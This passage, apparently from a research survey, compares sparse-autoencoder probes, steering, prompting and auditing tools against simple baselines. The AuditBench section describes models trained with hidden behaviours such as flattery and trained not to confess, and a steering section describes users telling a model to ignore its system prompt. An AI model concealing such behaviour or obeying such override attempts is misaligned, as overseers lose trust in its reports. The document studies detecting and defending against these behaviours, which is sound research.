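A few months earlier, the paper's two lead authors had reached a more favourable conclusion. In a post covering about sixty datasets, they called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. SAE probes had beaten the best baseline in 27% of cases, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. They did better still when many labels were wrong. In a second post, signed Subhash and Josh, the lead authors wrote that SAEs had repeatedly looked promising, but that the improvement disappeared once the two of them "tried hard to find a strong baseline method".

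This pattern fits some of their results better than others. In the scarce-data comparison, the first post already used a strong baseline, since it took the best of five ordinary methods by test score. The more important change was in how they measured usefulness. A method can win on a quarter of tasks and still be no help to someone who cannot tell in advance which tasks those are. Suppose SAE probes beat the baseline by 2 points on 27 tasks out of 100 and lose by 2 points on the other 73. Someone who always knew which method to use would gain an average of 0.54 points over the baseline, while someone who chose by tossing a coin would lose 0.46. The "quiver of arrows" measures how much of the possible gain a practitioner would get.

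A stronger baseline did make the difference in the experiments on whole passages, which followed up an earlier result from Anthropic. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described work on SAE latents in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they called preliminary. According to Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the SAE-based classifiers were slightly better than ordinary ones at detecting misuse related to biology.

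Bricken and colleagues had used max-pooling, which records the highest value that each latent reaches anywhere in the text. This suits latents because most of them are zero most of the time, so a high maximum means that the latent's concept probably appeared somewhere. For their baseline, they also took the maximum of each entry in the raw activations. But a single entry rarely tracks one concept, and the maximum of entry 1 might come from the third token and the maximum of entry 2 from the fortieth, which produces a vector that the model never computed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling works poorly on raw activations.

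They therefore built a better baseline, the attention-pooled probe. It learns two directions, *q* and *v*. The first determines how much weight each token gets, and the second determines what the probe reads from it:

score = Σ_t a_t (v·x_t), where a_t = e^(q·x_t) / Σ_s e^(q·x_s)

Here *x_t* is the activation at token *t*. Suppose a text has three tokens whose products with *q* are 0, 0 and 3, and whose products with *v* are 0.2, −0.1 and 2.0. The weights are about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, and the score is 1.82. A plain average of the products with *v* would be 0.70. The probe can therefore use a strong signal at one token with little dilution, the same advantage that max-pooling gave the latents.

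On a random sample of sixty datasets, the experimenters counted how often an SAE probe did best:

| SAE probe | Baseline | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, the version each side used was chosen with validation data. More than half of the apparent advantage of pooling disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text. However, the drop from 19.6 to 8.7% may represent only five datasets, since all three percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 46 (1, 9 and 4). SAEs still had an advantage on a few tasks.

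This comparison makes the Anthropic result less persuasive but doesn't refute it. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have access to the biology dataset, which might be one of the few where SAE probes really are better. To find out, someone would need to run an attention-pooled probe on that dataset.

### Finding faults in datasets

The other reversal concerned interpretability, where the lead authors had been most excited about SAEs. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a human or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single SAE latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The experimenters checked the data and found that ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and human texts more often ended with a space. The SAE had therefore exposed a spurious cue in the dataset, as supporters of SAEs had hoped.

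Logistic regression could expose it too. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the trained probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. This method needs a large body of text and someone to look at the results, but no SAE.

A second case involved CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including several that the dataset labelled as correct, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Logistic regression flagged the same sentence, along with others that are just as clearly wrong. To estimate how common such errors are, the experimenters asked three large language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. When CoLA's creators had people check the labels, the disagreement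 was 13%, so the language models may have been too strict.

The single latent was about as accurate as logistic regression on the test sentences as a whole, but considerably more accurate on those that the models flagged as mislabelled. This is less impressive than it may seem, because a classifier that is equally accurate overall and 30 points better on the mislabelled quarter must be 10 points worse on the other three quarters. The latent was less influenced by the wrong labels, but it also missed things that can be learned from the correct ones.

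SAEs still had practical advantages for this work. Subhash and Josh found the faults considerably easier to spot with latents, because public websites already list a description and examples for each one. They also expected their logistic-regression method to miss some cues. A probe gives a single direction, and running it over other text mainly shows what dominates that direction. The highest-scoring tokens may not reveal a spurious cue that is only the second or third most important, whereas an SAE would list that cue's latent separately.

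SAE probes still used spurious cues, even with readable latents. One latent classified three categories of news article with an AUROC of about 0.99. Its automatic description referred to mathematical and programming notation, but Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was separating the texts by length. Someone who relied on the description alone would have known that something was wrong without being able to identify the cue.

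### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a single task in more depth, training probes to detect when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. As in the larger study, they expected a probe on a few latents to capture the important concepts and ignore incidental ones, and so generalise better to unfamiliar data.

They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test. Some harmful requests came with added text meant to disguise them or to persuade the model to comply. Some harmless requests contained alarming words but asked only for a harmless operation on the text. The out-of-distribution test took requests from other sources and used disguises and harmless operations that did not appear in training. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or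 not the model would have refused it.

Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. This surprised the team, who had thought harmful intent was a complicated property.

The best single latent was much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but lost accuracy on the out-of-distribution test. Smith and colleagues call this performance "distinctly worse" in their summary, but in their detailed results they describe only a small remaining gap from five latents upwards. They had predicted that the sparse probes would generalise better, but the dense probe did, even though it had far more freedom to pick up spurious cues.

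The SAEs may have underperformed because Google had trained them on ordinary text rather than conversations, so they might lack latents for things that matter mainly in a chat. The team tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones, with similar results. Fine-tuning produced much better single latents, some of which performed nearly as well as the dense probe, but overall it closed only about half of the gap.

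Another experiment separated two possible causes. A probe on a few latents might do badly because it uses too few of them, or because the SAE has already lost the relevant information. To isolate the second cause, Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all the active latents. This table shows how much AUROC the probes lost compared with probes on the true activations:

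| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Reconstruction barely reduced the probe's performance on familiar data. On the out-of-distribution test, the dense probe ranked fewer than one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the wrong order. With reconstructions, the figure rose to four or five in a hundred. A plausible explanation is that familiar data contain many cues that are each good enough, so losing a few doesn't matter. When requests are disguised in unfamiliar ways, most of those cues would stop working, and the probe would need some of the information that the SAE left out. These probes could use every latent, so sparse selection cannot have caused this part of the loss.

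Smith and colleagues discuss several other explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, especially since it depends partly on the judgement of the people who wrote the labels. The SAE may also have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form. Spurious cues may have latents too. In the review example, a latent for exclamation marks separates the training data perfectly, so a procedure that keeps the latents with the largest differences would keep it. Splitting an activation into concepts makes it easier for a person to remove the wrong ones, but it doesn't make the training procedure remove them. The team came to doubt whether even an ideal SAE should generalise better than a linear probe.

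The dense probe scored above 0.999, so the experiment could not have shown an SAE doing noticeably better. SAEs also contributed to the dense probe's success. While inspecting SAE latents, the team noticed that the harmful training examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. They corrected this and some formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would probably have learned these accidental differences and generalised less well. The team think they might have found the problems without SAEs, but are not sure they would have looked.

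The task may also explain why pooling mattered less here than in Anthropic's experiment. In a chat model, a special token marks the end of the user's message, and a probe on that token alone did about as well as one that took the maximum over the message. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about the request at that token. Signs of biology-related misuse may be spread throughout a text, which would give pooled latents a larger advantage over a last-token baseline.

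### Why some studies favour SAEs

The strongest contrary result from 2025 is in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant and colleagues. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Gallifant's team used all the latents in the dictionary instead of a small selection, pooled them over all tokens, and binarized each one using a threshold. Their classifiers beat ordinary probes on safety-relevant datasets, but the ordinary probes used only the last token.

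The 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues argues against attributing the whole disagreement to that weak baseline. Both research groups tried pooled latents, so pooling alone can't explain the disagreement. They also used different datasets, classifiers and ways of selecting latents, any of which might matter. The attention-pooled probe was a better baseline and reduced the SAE advantage within one study, but that result doesn't establish how much of the difference between the two studies is due to the weak baseline.

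Kantamneni and colleagues tested one of the other differences by repeating their pooled experiment with yes-or-no latents, using the same threshold as Gallifant and colleagues. The SAE probes got worse, so Kantamneni and colleagues are less likely to have missed a simple way to improve them, but the test used 128 latents rather than the whole dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a study that would vary pooling, selection and the classifier one at a time, while keeping the model, layer, data, labels and amount of tuning the same. Until someone runs it, the best explanation of the positive results is that SAE probes can beat a baseline that reads only the last token, at least on some datasets. Testing an attention-pooled baseline on Gallifant and colleagues' own data would be a much easier first step.

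### A test where the right answers are known

Nobody knows which concepts a real language model uses. If an SAE has no good latent for harmful intent, the SAE may be working correctly and the model may have no such concept. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from known features. It gives each of 16,384 features its own direction in a 768-dimensional space and adds up the directions of the active features. As researchers expect in real models, some features tend to occur together and others form hierarchies, such as golden retrievers being a kind of dog.

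Each feature is a linear direction by construction, which is the assumption behind SAEs. Even so, SAEs recovered the features imperfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent with the feature whose direction was most similar, and counted how often the latent was active when the feature was. They scored the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects):

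F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best type of SAE reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes on the same activations reached 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Their accuracy was 0.9998, but most features are rare, so a classifier that always predicted "absent" would also be highly accurate.

In the same experiment, allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall and lowered precision, so the latents detected more of the features' true appearances but also gave more false alarms. The type of SAE that reconstructed the activations best had poor F1 scores, so a developer who used reconstruction error to choose between these SAEs would have picked the wrong one. As the features became more crowded, this type's reconstructions improved but its latents matched the features less well.

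These results weaken the defence that SAEs fail only because real concepts are not linear directions. They do not rule it out for harmful intent or any other particular concept, since artificial data can leave out complications that nobody has thought of. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, which encourages a latent to mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately, because they expect a real model to have more features than any SAE has latents. An SAE with more latents might do better.

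The comparison between 0.974 and 0.88 is also unfair, because each probe learned from labels that showed when its feature was present, while the SAE had no labels. The scoring counted a latent as active whenever its strength was above zero, with no adjustment of the threshold. The probes also covered the 4,096 most frequent features, not necessarily the ones that the latents matched. Logistic regression therefore serves as a ceiling here, as it did for CCS. For a practitioner who wants to detect one known concept and has labelled examples, the ceiling is the relevant number, because they can train the probe.

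## Does prompting do as well as steering or reading a model's activations?

Prompting is the simplest baseline for steering a model and for reading its activations. Someone who wants a model to mention baseball can add a "baseball" direction to its activations or just tell it to. To find out whether a text is about baseball, they can train a probe or just ask a language model. Until 2025, no benchmark compared these options directly over many concepts.

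### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is such a benchmark, built with the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It covers two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of the latents in Google's SAEs, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses as negative examples.

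To test steering, the team gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and steered it while it answered. A language model then graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any grade makes the whole score zero, as when a model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question. This rule matters because stronger steering made every method's answers less relevant. The team tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each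 concept, and the team put it before the instruction.

In the detection test, each method had to separate new texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, including hard cases in which a related word had a different meaning. The prompting baseline asked a language model to rate how strongly the concept was present. This table gives averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
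|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains small edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
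| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, but its lead depended on model size. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT both scored about 0.7. On the 9B model, prompting scored almost 1.1 and LoReFT about 0.77. Larger models usually follow instructions better, which directly helps prompting but may do little for steering vectors.

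SAEs also lost to difference in means, though less clearly than the averages suggest. When the team compared scores concept by concept, counting ties as half a win, difference in means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, while prompting beat the SAE on 94.5%.

For detection, three methods that read activations (difference in means, linear probes and ReFT-r1) did slightly better than prompting. The differences among those three were not statistically significant. However, a classifier that only counts words came within three points of the best method. The texts were synthetic and most of the concepts could be identified from their vocabulary, so the test provides little evidence about whether activations reveal anything that the text does not. Probes still take less compute than prompting, because the model produces its activations anyway, whereas a prompt needs another run of a language model.

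The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst steering methods. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first entry of an activation, and unrelated noise adds the same random amount to both entries. The best direction for a probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise. But the concept changes only the first entry, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction would also lower the second entry, which the concept doesn't change.

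The two SAE rows show a similar split between detection and steering. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The poor first detection result therefore came largely from inaccurate descriptions of the latents. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these automatically written descriptions were partly responsible for the SAEs' performance.

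### Choosing better latents

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that the benchmark steered with the wrong latents. Some latents respond to something in the input and others change the output, but the paper finds that few do both. One latent in an early layer responded to the word "primary". Turning it up slightly had no useful effect, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent, in a later layer, promoted "hair" without responding to that word in the input, and turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

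To find latents of the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most strongly promotes. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up, and look at whichever of those tokens now ranks highest as the next word:

output score ≈ (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

If "hair" becomes the most likely next word with a probability of 0.8, the latent scores about 0.8. The calculation takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled data. Discarding latents with a score below 0.1 gave these results on the 9B model:

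| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as first reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered scores with the original figures. Their own run scored higher than those figures even without the filter, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering multiplied that run's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. It also drops the concepts whose latents fail the test, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. Even with these advantages, the SAE scored about half as much as prompting at one layer and less than half at the other.

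In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) focus on the descriptions. They relabelled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a latent with a tag if the latent was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

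With these labels, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to the benchmark's original score for LoRA and equalled it on several forums, but it still did not match prompting. The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE, because the LoRA score comes from the old concepts and the new ones seem to be easier. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because "baseball" is clearer to the model than an automatic description of a latent. Only the comparison between SAE steering and prompting used the same labels for both methods.

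Steering nearly matched prompting on the concept grade alone, so most of the remaining difference came from steered answers being less relevant or less fluent. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They also found that using Arad and colleagues' output score improved their own results only modestly, so accurate labels may make much of the filtering unnecessary. The best way to select latents is still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach for steering either.

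Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. That explains why prompting wins, but it doesn't help a practitioner choose between prompting and steering. The objection matters more in research. If turning up a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for the label, whereas a prompt about baseball provides no evidence about the latent.

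### Training better steering vectors

Another reply is to improve the training of steering vectors instead of using SAEs. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS), which learns from pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the response with the concept when the vector is added to the activations, and the other response when the vector's direction is removed from them. RePS also varies the steering strength at random, which makes training more stable.

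The same objective can train LoRA and LoReFT. This table compares prompting with a RePS vector and with the best of the three RePS-trained methods:

| Model and layer | Prompting | RePS vector | Best RePS method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.759 |
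| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.269 |

Well-trained steering can beat prompting on a small model, but prompting leads on every model from 9B upwards. The two largest models were tested on only 100 concepts and could write longer answers, so their scores can't be compared with the smaller models' scores, but scores within each row can still be compared. In an ablation on the 12B model, a vector trained with the ordinary language-modelling objective, but with the same tuning and random strengths as RePS, scored 1.219. This was almost as high as RePS's score, so the new objective seems to have added little on that model.

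Steering had a clearer advantage when users told the model to ignore its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues first tested how well each method kept a concept out of the model's answers when a language model had rewritten the users' requests to draw it out. Prompting was again better, scoring 1.258 on the 27B model against 1.031 for the RePS vector. They then had users tell the model to disregard its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and measured how well each method suppressed 20 concepts that a program could check for. On the 27B model, the vector scored 0.734, while an instruction in the system prompt scored 0.275, or 0.135 when it was repeated after the user's message.

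The system prompt scored 0.427 on the 12B model and did worse on the 27B model. A model that follows instructions better also follows an instruction to ignore earlier ones. A steering vector is not part of the conversation, so a user cannot override it this way. The vector may have weaknesses that this attack does not test, because the attack was designed to override written instructions. Another attack used a prompt containing many example exchanges that broke the rule. The vector resisted this attack much better than an instruction placed before the user's message did, but only about as well as one placed after it.

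### Choosing the output language

On one benchmark, steering beats prompting even with cooperative users. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026), the language benchmark mentioned earlier, has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and the model must answer in a specified language whatever the language of the question. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is, both as percentages. Steering with difference in means scored 84.5, and an SAE-based version scored 42.3. With prompting, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.7 when the question ended with an English instruction such as "Respond in German", and 67.3 when the instruction was in the target language.

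Prompts scored only 7.1 when the target was English, which is surprising for a model trained mostly on English, but this result accounts for little of the difference between the methods. Over the other 31 languages, the plain mean is about 81.5 for difference in means and 65.5 for the English-language prompts. (The benchmark's overall averages for these two methods are a few points higher than the plain means of their language scores.) Prompts did better in six languages, some by a wide margin: Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. In Maltese, the better prompt scored 68.7 and difference in means scored 15.6.

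Difference in means had done badly in the benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, and it probably succeeded here partly because it had more data. The language directions came from averages over 10 million tokens per language, compared with 144 responses for each concept in the earlier study. Language also affects nearly every word of an answer, whereas a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge has to fit in somewhere without displacing the topic. The prompts were also weaker, since they were fixed one-line instructions, while the steering scores come from the best layer and strength that the experimenters found. Finding out how much of the lead is due to steering itself would require tuning the prompts just as carefully.

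The 42-point gap between difference in means and its SAE version may come partly from the mismatch in layers mentioned earlier. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the layers as 20 for difference in means and 25 for the SAE version. SAEs existed for only some layers, so the experimenters also had fewer settings to choose from. Scoring the plain difference in means at layer 25 would show how much of the gap is due to the layer.

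### Describing how two models differ

Steering and detection both start from a known concept. SAEs might be more useful for discovery, where nobody knows what to look for. One example is model diffing, which aims to find systematic differences between two models, such as a new version and the one it replaces. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared an SAE-based pipeline with one that uses only language models.

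Both pipelines start from two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts, which come from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler pipeline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses. An algorithm groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis of the form "model A does X more than model B". In the SAE pipeline, a separate "reader" model processes all the responses, and an SAE breaks down the reader's activations into latents. The latents whose frequency differs most between the two sets of responses become hypotheses of the same form.

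A language model judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it decided whether the behaviour applied to either response and, if so, to which one more strongly. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour applies, and its accuracy is the share of those on which the behaviour is stronger in the model the hypothesis predicts. Measuring the two separately distinguishes a rare behaviour from a poor hypothesis. For example, one model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts) but an accuracy of 100%.

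The pipelines had similar accuracy and frequency in all three experiments, and other language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting. The simpler pipeline's descriptions were consistently more abstract. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both pipelines found that the newer one used more tables. The simpler pipeline described this as using tables to present organised information, while the SAE pipeline reported more vertical bars and hyphens, which mark out a table in plain text. A direct count confirmed the rise, from 0.7% of responses containing a table to 13.9%.

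Each pipeline also found things the other missed. Only the simpler one detected that the model trained on financial advice had become much terser, averaging 68 tokens per response instead of 496. Only the SAE pipeline found that model's enthusiasm for aggressive, high-growth strategies, and in the Gemini comparison it explicitly reported more mathematical notation. The evaluation can't show which pipeline misses more, because it scores only the hypotheses a pipeline proposes.

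The remaining experiment used a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been fine-tuned to assume that its user was female, and both pipelines missed this planted behaviour. They did report side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. A later check showed that the model never stated the assumption in its responses to these prompts, and few of the prompts gave it a reason to.

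No method that looks only at those responses, including the SAE pipeline, could have found the assumption. The pipeline's SAE analysed the activations of the reader, not those of the models being compared. The study therefore shows that an SAE was no better overall than a language model at analysing text. Kempf and colleagues think it plausible that the fine-tuned model's own activations would have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

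### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave some of their tools access to the internals of the model under investigation. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing how the model behaves. They then trained all the models not to confess. One model in each pair learned this by imitating evasive answers, and the other through a stricter procedure that also penalised confessions.

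An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. The experimenters ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 investigations per tool, covering only 14 behaviours.

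| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations, but all involve more than asking the model questions. Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling lets the investigator write the beginning of the model's answer. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. Marks and colleagues had used this technique in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, an exercise to find a model's hidden objective.

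These techniques gave no benefit when the investigator had to write every prompt itself. They became effective when a second language model generated a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many different inputs. The gain was concentrated in the models trained on documents. When those models had received the milder training against confession, text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of investigations. Gains were modest for models trained on example conversations and mostly disappeared after the stricter training.

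Tools that use a model's internals helped in some cases. On the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. The best of the five were activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words, and steering vectors built from prompts that elicit confessions. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, gave little benefit on any type of model.

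The comparison doesn't cleanly test what a model's internals can reveal, because the tools that read activations ran on 50 generic prompts, while the best prompting tools generated varied inputs and could take hints from the investigator. If a behaviour appears only when a certain country comes up, activations from unrelated prompts may contain little trace of it. Running the activation tools on the same generated prompts would be a fairer test. The results also depend on the investigator, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without improving the success rate, because the investigator used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

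### When a prompt is not enough

The resistance of steering vectors to hostile users is the best evidence here that access to a model's internals can do something a prompt cannot. The evidence that such access helps uncover hidden behaviour is weaker. Kempf and colleagues' planted assumption shows that outputs can fail to reveal a behaviour, but not that activations would reveal it. The tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' study did extract useful information from activations, but mostly on models that the best prompting tools could investigate even better. The sleeper-agent detector described earlier comes closer because it detected the trigger from activations, but the account above includes no prompting baseline for it.

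Explaining how a model reaches an answer is a different task, and prompting is not a real alternative for it. A model's description of its own reasoning is another output, and checking it requires evidence about the computation. Steering can supply some of that evidence, but only with suitable controls. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that replacing an activation with an SAE's edited reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture. The effect then mixes the intended edit with the reconstruction error. Adding the error back gives

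h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where *D* contains the latents' directions, *z* their original strengths and *z′* the edited ones. Suppose the experimenter raises one latent's strength from 1 to 3. The activation then changes by exactly twice that latent's direction, and everything else in it stays the same.

An edit to a model's activations can change its answer as intended and still mislead researchers about how the model normally produces that answer. The survey describes an example from a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combines two parts. One part tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction carries the concept's signal into the second part, which changes the answer through a route the model had not been using. Steering with this direction would still do well on a benchmark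 that compares steering with prompting.

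## What do random labels, random features and random search recover?

PCA, logistic regression and prompting are methods someone might sensibly use, but researchers also test null baselines that nobody would choose in practice, such as labeling training data by coin toss or building a dictionary of concepts from random directions. For two well-known alignment methods, these baselines recovered much of the original score.

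### How internal coherence maximization works

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) has the same purpose as CCS: to draw out what a model knows without labels from people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM uses a model's outputs instead of its activations. It starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant, and searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives a set of labelled examples *D* the score

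U(D) = α · Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how much probability the base model gives to each example x_i's label y_i when the few-shot prompt contains the other examples with their labels. The term I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked "true". The weight α is usually 50.

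Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. There are 16 ways to label these true or false, but each claim contradicts its reverse, so only four are consistent. Mutual predictability is higher for the two in which honesty and correct code are both more harmless, or both less harmless, than their alternatives. Of those two, the base model assigns a higher probability to the one in which both are more harmless. Without the rule against contradictions, ICM could label every claim "true", which would make every label easy to predict.

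Nobody can try every possible labelling of two thousand examples, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples, typically eight, at random, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled, and give it the label that the base model finds most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the best score.
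4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2. The search can pick an example again, so it can correct early mistakes.

A new label adds a negative term to the sum, so it usually raises the score only if it makes other labels easier to predict. If the new label has a probability of 0.9 and doesn't change the probabilities of the others, the score drops by 5.3 at α = 50. ICM keeps such a label 59% of the time on the first step, when *T* is 10, but less than 2% of the time by step 1,000, when *T* is about 1.3.

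Wen and colleagues then trained models on the finished labels. They tested whether the models could recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), true answers to questions that invite a common misconception (TruthfulQA), the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and the man's post when given one blog post by a man and one by a woman.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | CCS |
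|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human annotator per example) | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The team at first thought these results were too good to be true. They deleted the true labels from the data file and ran the algorithm again, and one member replicated the findings with separate code on another model. They also compared ICM with prompts without examples, commercial chat models and labels from GPT-4o. But none of their baselines used random labels alone, or simply fed the model's own predictions back to it.

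### Few-shot prompts with random labels

Both baselines come from *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, a January 2026 paper by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues. One co-author, Fabien Roger, had also worked on ICM. The simplest version puts a few examples in the prompt and labels half of them "true" and half "false" at random. These labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples still show a base model the task and the kind of answer that should follow.

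On GSM8K, accuracy was about 51% with no examples, 61% with four randomly labelled examples and 68% with 16 correctly labelled ones. The share of the gap recovered is therefore

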